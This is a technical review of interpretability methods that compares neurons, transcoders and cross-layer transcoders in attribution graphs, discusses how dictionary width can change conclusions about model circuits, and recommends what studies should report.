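Arora and colleagues score neurons with a method called RelP. Like attribution graphs, RelP freezes attention patterns and normalisation. It also freezes the factor by which each neuron's activation function scales its input. A neuron's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer, computed in this simplified model. The researchers then test the selected neurons in the original model.

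In subject-verb agreement tests, circuits made of hidden units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the components of the MLP's output vector. Using hidden units closed most of the gap between neurons and SAE features, and using RelP closed the rest. The comparison used SAEs eight times as wide as the activation vectors, so it doesn't show how neurons compare with wider SAEs or with transcoders.

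Connections between neurons are less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the model's preference, far too many to read.

For the question about Dallas, the method selected 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For five of the six groups, strengthening or suppressing the group could change the model's top answer. In most of a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state.

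The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found with a CLT in a different model. This is encouraging, but the researchers who picked the 23 neurons already knew which groups to look for. Using a fixed set of units avoids having to choose a width, but researchers still have to choose the groups.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder features directly. In the models they studied, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs correspond to different input directions. They therefore counted every neuron as two units and kept only the most active units on each token, typically 32 to 128 per layer. The resulting sparsified MLP works like a narrow transcoder that needs no training.

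Here, a neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both have a high cosine similarity, usually above 0.7, to those of the same neuron. The table shows how the number of neuron features changed with width in TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The layer has 10,240 neurons, and each transcoder had 64 active features per token. The last column compares only decoder vectors.

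| Features at this layer | Features with a match under a new seed | Neuron features | Neurons matched by a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 87% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 90% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 93% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 93% |

The number of features that reappeared under a new seed only slightly more than doubled as the width grew about thirtyfold. Their share of all feature activations fell from 30% at the smallest width to 14% at the largest. At that width, most of this layer's nodes in a graph would have no close counterpart after retraining, so comparing individual nodes would be nearly useless.

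The result depends partly on how the transcoders were trained. In the TopK transcoders, many features that matched no neuron had stayed close to their random starting values, which differ between seeds. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, about 67,000 features reappeared, but only about 13,000 features matched neurons. Some stable features therefore don't match neurons, and Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what those features represent.

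### One neuron, several features

Transcoders can also split neurons. In a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder with 262,000 features, matched neurons had a median of two features each, usually one for each sign. But at layer 21 of Gemma 3 4B, two features matched the same sign of one neuron, with average similarities of 0.70 and 0.68. The neuron is most active at a particular character position in a line of text, which is useful for predicting line breaks. Both features follow this pattern, but their peaks are shifted.

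Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that this may be better described as two features and a neuron covering parts of the same manifold than as a split. They also report that splitting and absorption don't appear by default in the transcoders they trained. Counting the features per neuron can't confirm this for the whole dictionary, because it would miss splits among features that match no neuron.

In a larger example, earlier research traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons at layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the same rule to look for transcoder features that write to the same part of the layer's output. They found 48 in a transcoder with 32,768 features and 87 in one with 131,072 from the same collection. A third transcoder, which they trained themselves, had only 50 among its 262,144 features, so width isn't the only factor.

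Switching off all 87 features reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, while switching off the 28 neurons reduced it to 23.6%. Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched neurons, and switching off only these reduced accuracy to 75.2%. Switching off only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the researchers consider them artefacts of training. However, switching them off along with the 63 lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 30.6%, which suggests they carry useful information when the other features are off.

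The matches also suggest grouping split features by putting all features that match the same sign of the same neuron into one supernode. Since the neurons are the same at every width, the groups would have a fixed reference. This would work best in late layers, where neuron features make up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for almost every transcoder tested. In early layers they make up a third or less. The grouping may work less well for CLTs, because preliminary results from two CLTs indicate that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles a neuron.

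### Where transcoders still help

With a single trained linear map per layer as its correction, a sparsified MLP reproduces the model's predictions better than transcoders do, although transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output more accurately. Adding further trained corrections improved the sparsified MLP's reconstruction but not its predictions. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to matter for reconstruction but not for the model's behaviour, so a wider transcoder's lower reconstruction error is weak evidence that it explains the model better.

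Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the MLP and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The Gemma 3 4B transcoder scored about 0.3 out of a maximum similarity of 1. Its neuron features alone matched that score, while its other features scored about 0.05 without them. This is a concern for attribution graphs, whose edges depend on how features respond to their inputs.

In graphs with only 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, meaning that they left less of the computation unexplained. TopK transcoders did not score higher than neurons.

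The strongest objection to using neurons is that they are hard to interpret when only weakly active. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten texts that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asked it which unit a new text belonged to. When the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the texts came from the whole range of activations, scores fell noticeably more for neurons than for transcoder features. A description based on a neuron's strongest examples may therefore be wrong for a prompt on which the neuron is only moderately active.

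When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it uses three neurons at layer 22 that also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder helps here because it has features specifically for "red", each of which combines two to four neurons. But a narrow transcoder may do little more than copy neurons imperfectly, so Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against expansion factors below four.

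## Which conclusions depend on the width

Some conclusions from an attribution graph are about the model, for example that it works out "Texas" before answering "Austin", and these could hold at any width. Others are about a particular feature, which a different dictionary might not have. The table lists five common claims, roughly in order of how much a change of width could mislead a reader. The order is a judgement, because researchers have direct evidence from several widths for only two of the claims.

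| Claim | What a wider dictionary could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model takes a certain intermediate step | Reveal the step, or merge it with another | Indirect, from different kinds of unit |
| The graph explains a certain share of the output | Raise the share | Direct, from CLTs of several sizes |
| There are a certain number of parallel mechanisms | Split one mechanism into several | Indirect, from single dictionaries |
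| A given feature is necessary | Spread its role over several features | Indirect, from groups of different sizes |
| One feature represents a concept across prompts | Replace it with narrower features | Direct, from the "during" experiment |

### An intermediate step exists

A wider dictionary can reveal a step that error nodes had hidden, but it can also hide a step by replacing separate features for the city and the state with a single feature for "Dallas, Texas". Finding a step is therefore stronger evidence than failing to find one. A graph may have no "Texas" group because the model went straight from Dallas to Austin, because the dictionary lacks a suitable feature, or because pruning removed that feature.

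The "Texas" step has held up across larger changes than a change of width. Researchers have found it with CLTs, per-layer transcoders and neurons, though not always in the same model. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" in Gemma 2 2B and found features for Texas that led to features for saying "Austin", as well as shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

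Patel and colleagues compared transcoder features and neurons in the same model, using 100 questions about capitals. Each neuron had two descriptions, one for positive and one for negative activations, and the graph used the one that matched the sign of its activation on the prompt.

| Average per graph | Transcoder features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 44.6 | 148.1 |
| Grouped nodes | 26.8 | 32.1 |
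| Ungrouped nodes | 17.8 | 116.0 |
| Share grouped | 60.2% | 21.6% |

The number of nodes differs partly because Patel and colleagues chose to keep the top 150 neurons in each graph, so that the number of grouped nodes would be similar for both kinds of unit. This choice probably also affects the share of neurons that were grouped, because a smaller limit would have removed the least influential neurons, which may also be the hardest to group. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept.

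The neuron graph for Burlington lacked a Vermont group, and the one for Wilmington lacked the Philadelphia and New Jersey groups that appeared in its transcoder graph. Both kinds of graph describe the same model, so the missing Vermont group doesn't show that the model skipped that step. The information could be spread over neurons whose descriptions don't mention Vermont.

This comparison shows that a conclusion can depend on the choice of unit, which is different from the choice of width. Two transcoders of different widths are probably more alike than a transcoder and a set of neurons, so we can't use the comparison to estimate how often a step would disappear at another width.

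Some steps have to exist at every width. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that is active only when two numbers add up to 5. No feature can do this by reading the two numbers directly, because its preactivation would be a constant plus one contribution from each number. The preactivations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would then have the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, since both pairs use the same four contributions. A feature active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also be active on at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4.

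So no feature can detect an exact sum directly from the two numbers. There must be a step in between, which the CLT represents with lookup-table features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This argument holds for any dictionary with this kind of encoder, and for neurons that work the same way. Width can still change how many features make up the step and which combinations each feature covers.

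### The graph explains a certain share of the output

Completeness and replacement scores rose with CLT size, so a statement such as "the graph explains 61% of the output" describes the dictionary as much as the model. That percentage also depends on how many units the graph may use. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's neuron graphs, the replacement score reaches 1.0 once the graph includes the whole MLP, but such a graph would be far too large to read.

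A high share also doesn't mean that anyone understands that share of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues describe another major source of error, the gap between how people interpret features and what the features really represent. The descriptions are usually much too coarse to explain when a feature is active and how strongly. A feature counts fully toward the replacement score even if its description is wrong, so a wider dictionary could raise the score by moving influence from error nodes to features that nobody has described correctly.

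A score of 0.61 also does not mean that the features alone would reproduce 61% of the model's behaviour. Shi and colleagues discuss an earlier method for finding circuits in which removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of those circuits depended on error nodes that nobody had interpreted.

### There are a certain number of parallel mechanisms

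Many graphs show several paths to the same answer. A wider dictionary could add paths by revealing one that was missing or by splitting one into several. For example, researchers can't yet tell whether the features for words that rhyme with "bent" reflect several rules in the model or one rule that the transcoder has split.

Patel and colleagues give an example where the number of paths could easily change with dictionary width. Gemma 2 2B completes "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best" with "Animated". The graph for this prompt contained a separate group of features for each of the most likely award categories, including animation and documentary, which suggests that the model processes several possible continuations in parallel. A narrower dictionary might have only one feature for award categories, and its graph would then show a single path.

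Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition show lookup-table features instead. Lindsey and colleagues think transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures like the helix, because their training rewards them for preserving information but not geometry. One operation on a curve could then look like many separate rules, and a wider dictionary might divide it into even more.

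The two accounts may be compatible. Ameisen and colleagues describe the CLT features as essentially high- and low-precision versions of the trigonometric method. But they also say that the CLT is not guaranteed to divide the computation in the simplest way, and that some of the less important features may be artefacts.

Interventions can help decide whether two paths are different mechanisms. For the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the output but a much smaller effect on the other group. Ameisen and colleagues take this as confirmation that the paths are parallel, but an overlapping split could give the same result, because two near-copies of a feature can both promote the answer without affecting each other.

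The claim that two paths are separate is more convincing when suppressing each one causes a different kind of mistake. In the problem 36 + 59, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed only the last digit of the answer, while suppressing those for the approximate size of either number weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. Near-copies of a single mechanism should cause similar mistakes, so counting kinds of mistake should depend less on width than counting paths, although nobody appears to have tested this. The mistakes are not fully predictable. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 9, the model answered 91, whereas adding the 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2.

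### A given feature is necessary

Splitting can make each feature look unnecessary when researchers suppress it, because the other parts of the split continue to work.

Suppose a feature contributes 6 units to a target, and a wider dictionary splits it into six equal parts that are active together. Researchers steer a feature by multiplying its activation by a number, the steering strength. A strength of 0 switches the feature off. A strength of −1 reverses its contribution from 6 units to −6, so the target's input falls by 12. The table shows how much input the target loses at three strengths.

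| Features suppressed | Strength 0 | Strength −1 | Strength −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original feature | 6 | 12 | 36 |
| One of the six parts | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| All six parts | 6 | 12 | 36 |

A single part would need a strength of −11 to have the same effect as the original feature at −1. Someone who tested the parts one at a time might conclude that none of them matters, even though together they matter as much as the original feature did.

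In Ameisen and colleagues' analysis of the "DAG" prompt, the group for saying a word whose second letter is A ("say _A") has one feature, while the group for saying a word that starts with D ("say D_") has six. Suppressing "say _A" at a strength of −1 had only a minor effect on the output, but the effect became visible when they increased the strength to −5. They attribute the weak effect partly to the group having only one feature. They say the effect of suppressing a group generally depends on both the number of its features and the strength of each feature's outgoing edges.

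The paper also gives an explanation unrelated to size. The "say _A" group affects the output indirectly, through the group for saying "DA". Suppressing the "DA" group at −1 also had only a minor effect, so any effect that passed through it would probably be small too. The intervention method can also hide indirect effects. It holds the MLP outputs fixed within a chosen range of layers, so a change early in the range can't affect features later in it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the weak effect comes from each cause.

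This comparison shows that the same steering strength can be a much weaker test for one group than for another. It doesn't measure the effect of width, because both groups come from the same dictionary. To compare groups from two dictionaries, researchers could choose strengths that change each group's total direct contribution by the same amount.

Higher strengths, such as setting a feature to −5 times its activation, may put the model in a state that never occurs on normal text, so an effect at −5 is weaker evidence of necessity than an effect at 0. Ameisen and colleagues often had to use negative strengths to change the model's answer at all. They suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph is right about what the features do.

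Features that were inactive at first can also make up for a suppressed one, so even a correct graph of the active features can be misleading about what would happen without one of them. This compensation is easiest to see in TopK dictionaries, where only a fixed number of features can be active at once. Li found that a graph of TopK SAE features predicted the effects of an intervention far better when the active features were selected again afterwards. Li therefore advises researchers who want to know which features will turn on or off to calculate the predicted change for every downstream feature, not only the active ones.

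A mechanism can also be important without being necessary. Ameisen and colleagues point out that several mechanisms often work in parallel, so the model may still give the right answer when one fails. A more reliable claim is that suppressing a named group at a stated strength lowers the answer's probability by a certain amount.

### One feature represents a concept across prompts

The "during" experiment by Ameisen and colleagues is the best evidence that width can change a conclusion. No feature was active on all twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and features appeared to become less general as the CLT grew.

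In the smallest CLT, the feature that was active on six of the twelve prompts would appear in both graphs for 23% of prompt pairs. In the largest CLT, the many "during" features that were active on only one prompt could never appear in both graphs. With the wider dictionary, a reader comparing two prompts would therefore find fewer shared features, although the model and its answers were the same.

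The narrow features may still be meaningful. Ameisen and colleagues suggest each one could represent a different kind of context where the word "during" fits. The experiment doesn't show whether the model treats these contexts differently, and it used only one word and twelve prompts. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so width may not be the only reason for the change.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes similarly narrow features in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had previously found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it, for many different starting years. Goodfire traced the prompt with a CLT and then tested the most influential features on about 100 starting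 years.

Some features were much narrower than the neurons. One affected the prediction only when the starting year ended in a number from 6 to 14, and another only when it ended in 11. Goodfire suggests that other prompts would reveal many similar features, each for its own range. Someone who saw only one graph could therefore think the model has a special rule for 1711.

This compares neurons with CLT features at one width, so it can't show whether a narrower CLT would have had broader features. The selection method probably contributed too, because Goodfire chose the features from one prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. The feature for 11 may also be less specialised than it seems, because in ordinary text it was active before many numbers under 30, in timestamps, dates and technical specifications.

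Claims about several prompts are therefore safer when they refer to groups of features. Researchers could group the "during" features and check whether at least one is active on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues note that this is hard to do by hand, because different members may be active on different prompts.

### The case for each width

Larger dictionaries capture more of the computation, and their features also seem easier to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues scored the features of their CLTs with two automated measures that use a language model. Larger CLTs scored better on both measures, though longer training may again explain some of the improvement. In every comparison, CLTs scored better than per-layer transcoders, and both types of transcoder scored better than neurons with weak activations set to zero.

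These interpretability scores are weak evidence that the features suit a particular question, because a dictionary can score well and still fail to reveal the mechanism a researcher wants to find. A narrow feature may be easier to describe because it is active in fewer situations. Patel and colleagues found a similar problem with groups. On addition problems, their groups scored 87% on a test where guessing would give 10%, yet almost none identified a step in the arithmetic.

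Researchers may also be unable to label very fine features. Ameisen and colleagues had trouble telling apart features that represent the size of a number at different levels of precision, even for addition, where they could check every problem. They expect dozens of slightly different features for refusal to be much harder to tell apart.

One reason to use a smaller dictionary is that its features may be at the level of detail a researcher needs. Ameisen and colleagues often found that their features were not at the level they cared about, and they say that a smaller CLT might help. However, it would capture less of the computation and make all the features coarser. Someone might want one broad feature for saying "during" but separate features for different digits, and a single width may not provide both.

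The remaining position is that no width is privileged. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several and using the one that suits the task. This position fits the evidence best. A search for a rare concept needs a dictionary wide enough to contain it, while a comparison of many prompts may work better with broader features or groups of features. However, researchers could try several widths and report only the one that shows the circuit they expected. They can reduce this risk by using separate prompts to choose the width before tracing the prompts they want to study.

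Considering what a graph is for won't resolve every disagreement between widths. If one graph implies that suppressing "Texas" will change the answer and another implies that it won't, at most one is right about the model. Intervening on the original model gives better evidence than either graph.

### What a study should report

Published studies already report many of the settings that affect the size of a graph. Hanna and Ameisen state that they traced back from only the 7,500 most influential feature nodes. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, reports limits of 8,192 feature nodes and ten output tokens. Goodfire reports more about the dictionary, including its width per layer (49,152) and in total (589,824), its L0 (79), its activation function and the amount of training data (100 million tokens).

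Readers need both kinds of information to judge whether a result might depend on width. The name of a collection isn't enough to identify a dictionary, because collections such as Gemma Scope 2 contain several for the same layer. A study should report:

- **The dictionary:** its exact name or file, type, width per layer and in total, L0, share of dead features and number of training tokens.
- **The graph:** the number of active features before any limit or pruning, the limit and thresholds used, and the completeness and replacement scores before and after pruning.
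- **The groups:** the features in each group, the rule for grouping them, and whether the researchers fixed the rule before they saw the graph.
- **The interventions:** the number of features suppressed, their total direct contribution to the target, the steering strength, the range of layers and the results for random groups of the same size.
- **Other widths:** every width the researchers tried, including those that did not show the expected circuit.

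If a study's main claim is about a single feature, a count of mechanisms or the absence of a step, the researchers should repeat at least that part of the analysis at a second width. This is much less work than testing whether a circuit stays the same at every width. If they can't, they should say they used only one width and limit the claim to that dictionary.
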